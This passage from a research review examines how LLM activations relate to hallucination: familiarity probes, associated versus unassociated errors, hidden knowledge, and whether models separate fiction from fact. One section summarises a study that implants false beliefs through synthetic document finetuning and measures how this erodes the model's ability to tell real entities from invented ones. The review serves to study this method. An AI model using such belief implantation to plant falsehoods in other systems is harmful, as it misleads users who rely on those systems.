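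The scores also pool all the entities, so a probe that mostly detected familiar names would do fairly well. One robustness test suggests this. In Gemma 2 2B, putting facts about different entities before the prompt lowered accuracy from 82% to 75%, while facts about the same entity lowered it to 65%. Facts about the same entity might make it seem familiar without helping the model recall the missing attribute. A better test would compare remembered and forgotten facts about the same person.

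Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of errors by comparing correct and incorrect answers from an earlier Gemma chat model, leaving out refusals. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73, well below the scores for familiar names in Bielik. In ordinary text, it fires on phrases about missing information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". It may be closer to the uncertainty signal a reader would want, but it misses many errors. False answers that rest on a strong association with a popular subject are even harder to detect, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models do not readily learn to refuse in these cases.

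### Why some questions invite a guess

When a name is unfamiliar, the kind of question affects whether the model invents an answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) created SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about invented entities, with 200 for each of 15 relations. These questions have no true answer, so the researchers counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

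They suspected that models guess more readily when a relation is linear, meaning that one simple formula turns the activation for a subject, s, into a good estimate of the activation for the right answer, o:

ô = Ws + b

W is a matrix and b a vector, both fitted on real examples of the relation, such as landmarks and their countries. To score a relation, Lu and colleagues measured how much closer the estimate ô is to the direction of o than s was, on examples left out of the fitting:

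Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

A formula like this also gives a result for a subject that doesn't exist. If the model uses something similar, it would map the activation for the invented "Tedoso Hall" to the part of activation space that represents countries, and output "United States". When no such formula fits, the model would need to have stored the specific fact, so a missing answer might be easier to detect.

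| Relation | Δcos | Invented subject | A model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 0.94 | Tedoso Hall | United States |
| Constellation of a star | 0.92 | Bolo-03459 | Scorpius |
| Chief executive of a company | 0.62 | Dalete Systems | Golan Vekstein |

As the last row shows, models sometimes invent answers for less linear relations too, but less often. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the hallucination rate was between 0.58 and 0.84 in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 0.58 in a model with 123 billion. All the subjects were invented, so unfamiliarity with a name can't be the only thing that determines whether a model refuses.

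The correlation doesn't show that linearity causes the guesses. A model may guess more readily when there are fewer possible answers. There are only 88 constellations and about 200 countries, but any name could belong to a chief executive. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still predicted hallucination after they controlled for simple measures of the range of answers, but they could not fully separate the two explanations. They did not test the mechanism by changing the models' activations.

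When the models gave wrong answers about real subjects, those answers were more often the right kind of thing if the relation was more linear. For example, one model named Nike, a company, as the developer of a camera accessory. On less linear relations, the models more often made up a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. Wrong answers about more linear relations therefore seem more likely to sound plausible to a reader. The models were also right more often on more linear relations when they answered, possibly because a shared pattern makes individual facts easier to learn.

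## Whether strong recall looks different from correct recall

A model can recognise a name and still recall the wrong thing about it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it credited Karpathy with the ImageNet paper. If activations separate well-attested facts from merely plausible claims, they should differ between such an error and a correct answer recalled just as strongly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They sorted wrong answers by how much each depended on what the model had learned about the subject.

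### Sorting errors by what produced them

The study used 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata facts about people, such as "The name of the mother of [person] is". The prompts covered fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, which have a single right answer and are hard to guess. Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, gave their most likely completion of each prompt.

Recalling such a fact depends on attention that carries information from the name to the end of the prompt. Cheang and colleagues blocked that attention and ran each prompt again, so the model had to name a mother without information about whose mother it was. The probabilities for the next token should change a lot if the original answer depended on the person, and hardly at all if it was a generic guess.

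They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the blocking, and m is their average, then

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where the sums run over all tokens. The result is 0 if the blocking changes nothing and 1 if the model moves all its probability to different tokens. A model that goes from 90% on one name and 10% on another to an even split scores about 0.15.

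The paper classes wrong answers as associated hallucinations if their divergence exceeds the average among correct answers, and as unassociated hallucinations otherwise. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an example of the first kind, because the model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago. "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Portland" is an example of the second, because the model has learned almost nothing about Johnston. People also make associated errors. The paper gives Obama studying in Chicago as an example of a correct completion, but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

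| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Most errors were therefore guesses. The frequency of each kind depended on the person's popularity, which Cheang and colleagues estimated from monthly Wikipedia page views. These are Llama's figures for the least and most popular of three groups.

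| Popularity | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| High | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Even for popular people, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones. But filtering out every unassociated error from Llama's answers would leave 4,912 answers, 29% of them still wrong.

### Detecting the two kinds of error

For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the subject's page views. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

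| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal that detects unassociated errors, where the model guesses, does much worse on associated errors, where it recalls something false. The best probe on Mistral fell from 0.92 to 0.63. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree scored about 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones in both models, evidently because a false association produces the same wrong answer fairly consistently.

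The activations at the last token help explain the drop. In the early layers they are similar for all prompts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, information about the particular person has made them differ, and the average is about 0.2 among correct answers and also among associated errors. Among unassociated errors it is still about 0.5, because little information about the person reaches the last token and the activations still mostly reflect the prompts' shared wording. A probe can learn to recognise this cluster of unassociated errors, but associated errors share no such feature and are scattered among the correct answers.

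This also affects attempts to train a model to refuse questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues finetuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions it had got wrong and keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. When the wrong answers in training were unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused questions with associated errors about as often as questions it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When the training used associated errors instead, the model still refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

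### How much the labels build in

Cheang and colleagues use attention blocking to sort the errors, then use it again to argue that correct answers and associated errors come from the same mechanism. They acknowledge that reusing the method makes the second result unsurprising, but they point to two other interventions, which corrupt the activations at the name or at the last token. Both changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.

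These interventions are not fully independent. What the model computes at the name can affect the next token only through attention, so corrupting the activations there and blocking attention to them disrupt the same pathway. The length of the activations at the name is better evidence because measuring it requires no intervention. Compared with correct answers, these activations in Llama's middle layers were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors and about the same length for associated errors.

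The circularity matters less for the detection results. The sorting picks out wrong answers that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so a probe can't rely much on weak recall to detect them. If the activations also carried a clear sign of correctness, the labelling would not stop a probe from finding it. The low scores are therefore good evidence that error detectors rely mostly on the strength of recall.

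These results are weaker evidence that no sign of correctness exists. The probe on the last token read only the final layer, whereas truth directions are often clearest in the middle layers. Its score of 0.69 is above chance, though the threshold might explain part of that. All associated errors have a higher divergence than the average for correct answers, and many correct answers fall below that average, so unusually strong dependence on the subject is a slight sign of error.

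Some errors may also be mislabeled as associated. A model could guess an Italian first name for the father of someone with an Italian surname, and blocking attention to the name would change that guess even if the model had learned nothing about the person. This mislabeling is probably uncommon, because it should also happen with obscure people, and only 1% of answers about them were associated errors. Finally, the experiment covers four kinds of fact about people and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

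### Evidence from the question and from the answer

Error detectors may use more than strength of recall. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) traced where probes get their information, using 12 models' answers to questions from four datasets. They blocked attention from the key words of each question to everything after them. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key words are "capital" and "South Carolina". If the probe's classification of the answer changed, they called the case question-anchored, and if it stayed the same, answer-anchored. Blocking attention from random words in the question had little effect.

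They then gave the model only its own answer, without the question. The probe's score changed substantially in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones, so the evidence in answer-anchored cases must be in the answer itself. In their example, the model adds that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House, which supports the answer even without the question.

Luo and colleagues found that question-anchored answers were more accurate and were about more popular entities. They conclude that the truth signal comes from the link between question and answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and from the answer alone when it doesn't.

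The way they sorted the cases could produce part of this pattern. If cutting an answer off from its question makes it resemble a guess, blocking would change the probe's "correct" verdicts to "wrong" but leave its "wrong" verdicts unchanged. The question-anchored group would then consist mostly of answers the probe had classified as correct, which would be more accurate and concern better-known subjects. However, another measurement also points to two groups. Before any blocking, Luo and colleagues estimated how much each verdict depended on attention to the question, and the estimates clustered around two values, one of them near zero.

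The answer-anchored signal seems unlikely to solve the problem of associated errors, because these mostly concern popular subjects, where the probe tends to rely on the link between question and answer. Cheang and colleagues found that attention to the subject is just as strong when the answer is wrong. Luo and colleagues did not test the two kinds of error separately, but they improved detection by predicting which pathway applied and adjusting the attention between answer and question accordingly. In Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA, which includes many obscure entities, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches. Scores may be lower on Natural Questions because errors about familiar subjects are harder to detect, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

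### Answers a model can rank but does not write

An error detector judges the answer a model gave. A related question is whether the model's activations favour the right answer even when it writes a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and give it a formal definition. For each question, they collect correct and plausible wrong answers, give every answer a score, and compute

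K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its activations gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. The output scores were the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activation after it processed the question and answer.

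The table shows Gemma-2-9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
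| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of P(True), which was always the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%.

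The practical gain was smaller. Each model's most likely answer was right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer wherever the samples lacked it.

The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions while the output scores had no such training. The probe's correct training examples were the models' most likely answers, and its wrong ones were sampled at high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The probe may therefore have learned partly to prefer tidy answers to odd ones. In the Volvo example, preferring answers that repeat a word from the question would also give a perfect ranking.

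Gekhman and colleagues do not separate associated from unassociated errors either. Most of their questions were too hard for the models, so many of the wrong answers were probably guesses with little connection to the subject. A weak association between the subject and the correct answer may be enough to rank that answer above these guesses. This would reconcile their result with Cheang and colleagues' finding that probes perform poorly when the wrong answer is also strongly associated with the subject.

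*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) suggests that a model can fail to write an answer that is present in its activations. Ruscio and Thompson tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on PopQA. They converted middle-layer activations into scores for possible answer tokens and checked whether the correct answer's first token scored higher than those of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind. It did in a substantial share of failures, even though the model wrote something else.

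At the end of the network, the outcome depends on the margin

M = z(correct) − z(strongest alternative)

where z is a token's final score before conversion to a probability. A correct answer with some support loses if the alternative has more, and frequent tokens tend to start with an advantage. Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers. In most of the models, this put the correct token first in the majority of failures. But the edit requires the experimenter to supply the answer, so it shows how much support was missing and not that the model had the knowledge. Most of the full answers were still wrong after the first token.

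A more informative test used facts that the model recalled with one phrasing of the prompt but not with another. Copying activations from the successful run into the failing one increased support for the right answer. For these facts, at least, the model had the information, and the phrasing determined whether the model recalled it.

### Comparing activations with better output scores

Claims of hidden knowledge depend heavily on how well researchers read the model's output. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report large gains from using activations instead. They took the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then used this direction to choose among the options in multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions rose from 46% to 59% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 48% to 80% in Qwen-2.5-7B. On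 TruthfulQA, it rose from 29% to 80% and from 40% to 81%, respectively.

The lower figures came from the average log probability per token of each answer's text, given only the question. This poorly measures which option a model would choose, because the score depends on wording and the options never appear together in the prompt. A fairer comparison would list the options under letters and use the probability of each letter. Armstrong and colleagues rely mainly on the weaker comparison, so their results don't show that activations contain more information than the best available output score.

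Armstrong and colleagues found that the direction from ARC-Challenge did not help a model choose among its own answers to open questions. The model wrote five answers to each question from TriviaQA. Using the direction to choose among them gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's most likely answer and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever there was one. They attribute this to format, because the options in ARC-Challenge are short and the model's answers were longer.

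The gains on TruthfulQA also depended on which questions were used to fit the direction. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted on ARC-Challenge improved accuracy by only 5 to 13 percentage points, while one fitted on 50 TruthfulQA questions improved it by 38 to 45 points. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that models represent this kind of truthfulness separately. The direction fitted on TruthfulQA may also reflect the wording of the benchmark's true answers, which could be more cautious than the wording of popular misconceptions.

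The comparison by Gekhman and colleagues is stronger because it includes P(True), in which the model judges an answer, though only one at a time. Having the models compare all the candidates in a single prompt might have narrowed the gap, as might training a classifier on the output scores with the same labelled questions as the probe.

Even P(True) can look worse than it is if the software reads the wrong token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a widely used kind of test in which the software looked for the probability of "True" while Qwen3 models were replying with an option's label. On 500 trivia questions, the resulting score was about 0, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Reading the token in the right place raised it to 0.76. P(True) was the best output score in Gekhman and colleagues' study but had an AUROC of only about 0.45 to 0.58 in Luo and colleagues'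 tests. A similar error could explain the difference, though Luo and colleagues' use of pretrained models without chat training may also have contributed.

Another approach is to measure how much activations improve a detector that already uses the model's output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combines several output signals into one baseline for a Qwen and a Llama model. Adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. On a task where an answer counts as correct if an identifier exists in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the baseline was already close to perfect. All four gains were statistically reliable, so the activations add a little information beyond the output signals.

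Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B's activations gave no clear gain over simple features of the question, such as its subject area and category, in predicting whether the model would answer correctly. Activations improved prediction accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the variation between test sets. Kazei argues that a model has to represent its decision to refuse, because the model itself makes that decision, but need not represent whether its answer is correct.

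Activations seem to hold more information about some numerical facts than the model's written answers do. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model fitted on a language model's activations often estimates economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, mainly for less common statistics. Fitting it usually took a few dozen labelled examples, but the advantage also appeared when none of the labels came from the statistic in question, which makes it less likely that the linear model just learned typical values from its training data. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. However, a model might estimate a statistic roughly correctly from general information about a region without having stored the figure.

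### Predicting one model's errors from another's activations

If a model has private information about whether it will answer correctly, a probe on its own activations should predict its errors better than a probe on another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They recorded each model's activations at the end of a question, before any answer, and trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Three datasets tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics.

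On the full test sets, probes on another model's activations usually did as well as probes on the target's own. On the trivia questions, for example, the probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC about 0.01 lower than the best probe on another model. Only Gemma's own activations had a consistent advantage on factual questions, and they were also the best for predicting other models' errors, which suggests they are more informative in general.

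Ashuach and colleagues point out that this comparison could hide private information. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so whatever in one model's activations predicts its own success will usually predict the other's too. They kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations then predicted its success better than the other model's did, by a small but statistically reliable margin in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage appeared from the early-to-middle layers onwards and generally grew with depth, as expected if it comes from recalling facts. They found no such advantage in mathematics.

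In a version of the test that included the larger Qwen-3-32B, the advantage on trivia questions was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC when averaged over layers, and 0.012 to 0.081 at the best layers. The published figures imply that even at the best layers, a probe on the target's own activations reached an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.61 on these questions. A model's activations therefore contain some private information about its factual errors, but far too little for a reliable detector.

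Restricting the test to disagreements may also exaggerate the advantage. If a probe on Llama's activations picks up whether Llama can recall the fact, it will wrongly predict that Gemma succeeds on every question where Llama succeeds and Gemma fails. This would lower the Llama probe's score without making Gemma's own activations more informative. The effect would inflate the result but not remove the evidence for private information, because it still requires that activations reflect what a particular model can recall.

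Familiarity with the topic accounts for a large share of the apparent self-knowledge that the probes detect. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses...", and trained new probes on the model's activations for that text. The new probes recovered 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on the factual datasets.

That shared signal could still be related to attestation, because models trained on much the same web text will tend to succeed on the same well-documented facts and fail on the same obscure ones. The fact that another model's activations can predict a model's correctness counts against the idea that a model has special access to its own correctness, but both models' activations may still reflect how well documented a topic is.

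## Whether models mark fiction as fiction

Many web pages say that Hogwarts, the school of magic in the *Harry Potter* novels, has four houses and a headmaster called Dumbledore, and they rarely disagree. But Hogwarts doesn't exist, and hardly anyone who writes about it asserts that it does. Fiction therefore separates consistent repetition from truth and from assertion as fact, which go together for ordinary facts. Claims about Hogwarts would look like claims about Eton College if a model's activations reflected only how often and how consistently text repeats a claim, but would look different if the activations reflected what sources assert as fact.

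Training may or may not lead a model to mark fiction as fiction. A model can continue a sentence from a Harry Potter novel without representing Hogwarts as fictional. But representing it as fictional helps the model predict other texts, such as an encyclopedia article that soon uses the word "fictional" or a guide to British boarding schools that omits Hogwarts.

In an early study, *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked nine models directly, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, whether each of 885 statements was true, varying the wording of the question slightly. The statements ranged from facts and misconceptions to fiction. Only two models gave reasonably consistent answers. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the models cannot separate truth from fiction, because the study compared the answers only with one another and not with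 the truth, and the inconsistencies were most common for controversies and misconceptions. Khatun and Brown also asked four of the models for stories in which a fictional claim, such as the existence of unicorns, is true. The stories typically began in a world without unicorns, where someone then discovered one. If anything, this suggests that the models took the real world as their starting point.

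### A probe with a third answer

An ordinary truth probe has to call every statement true or false, which leaves no place for claims about things that don't exist. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, describes a probe that can also answer "neither". They define the three answers by how strongly a model's parametric knowledge K supports a statement φ or its negation:

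- True: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- False: P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- Neither: both probabilities fall below their thresholds, ζ and ξ

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Their "neither" statements contain generated names, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". They made sure that these names do not occur in the real world or in fiction, which rules out names like Hogwarts.

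Most truth probes read the activation at the last token, but nobody knows in advance which token carries the signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use multiple-instance learning to find it. For the probe that detects true statements, the method works like this:

1. Treat each statement as a bag of activations, one per token. A true statement is a positive bag, which means that at least one of its tokens should carry the signal. False and "neither" statements are negative bags, in which no token should.
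2. Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups. At this stage it has to place only the most informative tokens of each positive bag on the positive side.
3. Score every token in the positive bags with this classifier. Keep a token as positive only if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia", since nothing before it can be true or false. Relabel all other tokens as negative.
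4. Train a new support vector machine on the individual tokens with these labels.

They repeat the procedure for false statements and for "neither" statements, then convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The resulting numbers can still be overconfident, so the last step is conformal prediction. It uses statements with known labels that were not used to fit the probe. It scores how badly the correct label for each statement fits the probe's output, then finds a threshold that, say, 90% of these scores fall below. For a new statement, it keeps every label whose score is below the threshold. The labels it keeps will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, provided the new statements resemble those used for calibration. If one label remains, the probe has a confident answer. If several remain, the probe is uncertain, and if none do, the statement is unlike anything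 in the calibration data. The probe can abstain in both of these cases. Abstaining is different from answering "neither", which means that the activations resemble those for invented names.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they also let ordinary true-or-false probes abstain, and counted each abstention as "neither". These probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. A simple three-class probe on the last token matched the new method within a subject but transferred less well to other subjects. Multiple-choice prompts gave lopsided results, with Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answering "false" far too often.

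They conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. The data support this, but the signal could simply reflect unfamiliarity. Every "neither" statement contains names absent from the model's training data, and Ferrando and colleagues had already found features that respond to such names. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) lists an even simpler cue, which is that the vector representing a name's token tends to be shorter for unknown entities, even before any layer has processed it.

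Unfamiliarity could also explain a second conclusion, that truth and falsehood are not opposites. The new probe's directions for "true" and "false" are not exactly opposite, but this could happen even if truth and falsehood were. Suppose activations have two dimensions, truth and familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and statements with invented names at (0, −1). If each direction is its group's position minus the average of the other two, the direction for "true" is (1.5, 1) and the direction for "false" is (−1.5, 1). Their cosine is about −0.38, whereas opposite directions would have a cosine of −1. Both directions tilt towards familiarity because each has to separate its group from the statements with invented names.

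The direction for "true" affects what models write. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered the activation just before the answer, for example after "The city of Riga is in". This changed the probability of the right answer more than that of a random answer of the same length. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations on their scale with their method, 0.41 with the method of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 with a difference-of-means direction.

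### Treating fiction as true

Dies and colleagues added statements from real works of fiction to these datasets. Examples include "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and "Snozzberry is a type of berry", which uses a word coined by Roald Dahl. They also made a second set of generated names, such as Eustapor, that imitate the letter patterns of fictional names rather than real ones. To check familiarity, they measured the probability that models assigned to the key words of each statement. On average, this probability was highest for true statements, followed by false, fictional and invented ones.

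They then tested how much a probe's treatment of real facts depends on the label given to unreal ones. The baseline probe learned to separate true statements from everything else. For each test they relabelled one group as true, for instance all the fictional statements, and trained the probe again on the same activations. The measure is the retraction rate, the share of true statements that the baseline probe had called true and the new probe did not:

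ρ = (true statements lost) / (true statements the baseline accepted)

If the baseline accepted 1,000 true statements and the new probe rejects 20 of them, the rate is 0.02.

Across 21 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, relabelling moved the boundary very little. Median retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word definitions. Relabelling invented statements often led to at least as many retracted facts as relabelling fiction, especially for medicines and words, but the rates are so low that small differences could change which led to more. The results were similar in neighbouring layers.

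This shows that a probe can treat fiction as true or as untrue with almost no effect on how it classifies real facts. That would be difficult if fictional statements were thoroughly mixed with either true or false ones, so the activations probably do distinguish the groups. But a linear probe could use the names alone to treat sentences about snozzberries differently, without learning anything about fiction in general. The retraction rate covers only true statements, so it doesn't measure how well the new probe recognises fiction.

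Placing the same statements in a prompt had much larger effects. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements of one kind before asking the models whether a real fact was true, false or neither. The table shows the median share of previously accepted facts that the models no longer called true.

| Statements placed in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns of real names | 51% | 49% |
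| Invented, with letter patterns of fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true in the story | 17% | 29% |

The two experiments use the same statements, but retraining a probe leaves the model's activations unchanged, while a longer prompt changes what the model computes. The gap between these rates and the earlier ones therefore doesn't mean that models are stable inside and unstable in their answers.

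Dies and colleagues attribute the difference between fictional and invented statements to familiarity. The order of the conditions stayed largely the same when they used 20 or 50 statements, or when the baseline prompt contained true statements, so prompt length is not the cause. Models may recognise Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon and keep it separate from real geography. Alternatively, the fictional prompts may be less strange. Many fictional cities have a real location, such as Quahog in Rhode Island, whereas the invented statements pair one meaningless name with another. After a hundred of those, a model could reasonably guess "neither" for the next statement too, and that counts as a retraction just as "false" does.

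The facts that the models gave up are more directly relevant to attestation. Dies and colleagues grouped these facts by their activations and had Claude Sonnet 4 compare them with similar facts that the models had kept. Rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine", were a recurring theme in 15 of the 21 models, and ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio, were one in 10. Models may therefore give up weakly attested facts first, although this analysis was exploratory and did not measure how often each fact appears in training text.

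### Asking whether Hogwarts is real

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tests this more directly by implanting false beliefs. It uses synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on many generated documents that all treat a chosen false claim as true, and examines whether this damages the model's general ability to tell what is real.

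Following a method from Nutter and colleagues, they asked Qwen3-8B questions such as "Is Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry real or fictional?" and began its answer with "It is". They then compared the probabilities of the next word being "real" or "fictional":

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They averaged p over three wordings and three system prompts (background instructions to the model). The separation score is the average p for 24 real entities minus the average for 24 unreal ones, so 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. They ran the test on two sets of pairs. One set pairs real entities with counterparts from well-known fiction, such as Eton College with Hogwarts. The other pairs them with inventions that can't have been in the model's training data, such as the mineral olivine with "orrenite".

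| Unreal entities | Model | p for real entities | p for unreal entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Known fiction | Finetuned on one false fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Known fiction | Finetuned to accept facts from a tag | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | Finetuned on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
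| Invented | Finetuned to accept facts from a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The rows for finetuning on one false fact are averages over 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different claim. The tag rows are for a single model trained on documents about many claims, where each document's claim comes before it in a marked part of the prompt.

Finetuning on a single false fact lowered the separation for invented entities from 0.938 to 0.620. Almost all of the change came from how the models classified invented things. They still classified real things as real, but they now gave invented things like orrenite an average 34% probability of being real. This makes sense if the original model classifies an unfamiliar name as fictional because it retrieves no information about it. The finetuning documents use confident, factual prose to describe things that never happened, which trains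 the model to treat unfamiliar claims as possibly real.

Known fiction held up much better, at 0.925, which suggests that the model has more specific knowledge about it. The model may have learned that Hogwarts comes from a novel, and documents about an unrelated claim don't contradict that. The difference is smaller when measured in odds. The odds that the model calls an entity real, calculated from the averages in the table, rose roughly 30-fold for known fiction and 65-fold for invented entities. Known fiction started with lower odds, so they stayed close to zero even after a large relative increase. The finetuning therefore seems to have weakened both judgements, but only the one about known fiction was strong enough to withstand it.

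### A separate marker, or familiarity and genre

These results have two possible explanations. A model might compute a distinct internal marker of fictional status whenever a fictional person or place comes up. Or it might only appear to mark fiction by combining two simpler signals, one for whether a name is familiar and one for whether the surrounding text reads like a story.

Familiarity can explain most of the results with invented names, but not the results on known fiction, because Qwen3-8B almost perfectly separated pairs such as Hogwarts and Eton College, which are both famous. Familiarity may also have had a small effect in the same data, since the original model gave the more obscure real entities, such as the town of Ravenglass, a slightly lower probability of being real than the famous ones (0.946 against 0.994). The question also has no "unknown" option, so "fictional" is the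 only way for a model to indicate that it doesn't recognize a name such as orrenite.

Genre is easy to detect from the words alone. In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024), classifiers that counted broad categories of words, such as verbs of perception and nouns for body parts, separated fiction from non-fiction with F1 scores of 0.886 to 0.998. F1 combines the share of fiction that was found with the share of detections that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The classifiers even distinguished first-person fiction from memoirs (0.964). A probe trained to tell passages in novels from passages in newspapers could therefore succeed without any information about whether the events happened.

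Models represent this kind of cue internally. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a chatbot's normal replies with role-play and stories. They describe an "immersive simulation mode" that distinguishes both from normal replies. But the model sometimes entered this mode in ordinary conversations too, so the mode reflects a way of writing more than whether a claim is fact or fiction. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studies internal features of narrative text. True stories are narratives too, and one of the paper's tests uses personal blog posts, so these features are also a poor guide to fiction.

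When a text is openly a story, though, Gemma 3 27B seems to keep the story's claims apart from its own answers about the world. Lampinen and colleagues had the model process a conversation in which a user requests and receives a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Afterwards, the model's activations for questions about the story's subject had hardly moved along the factual direction. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as Gemma had a larger effect, but much smaller than that of the role-play conversations about consciousness and chakras. The user's request made it obvious that the text was fiction, so the result doesn't show that the model would also set apart a fictional claim in a plain sentence.

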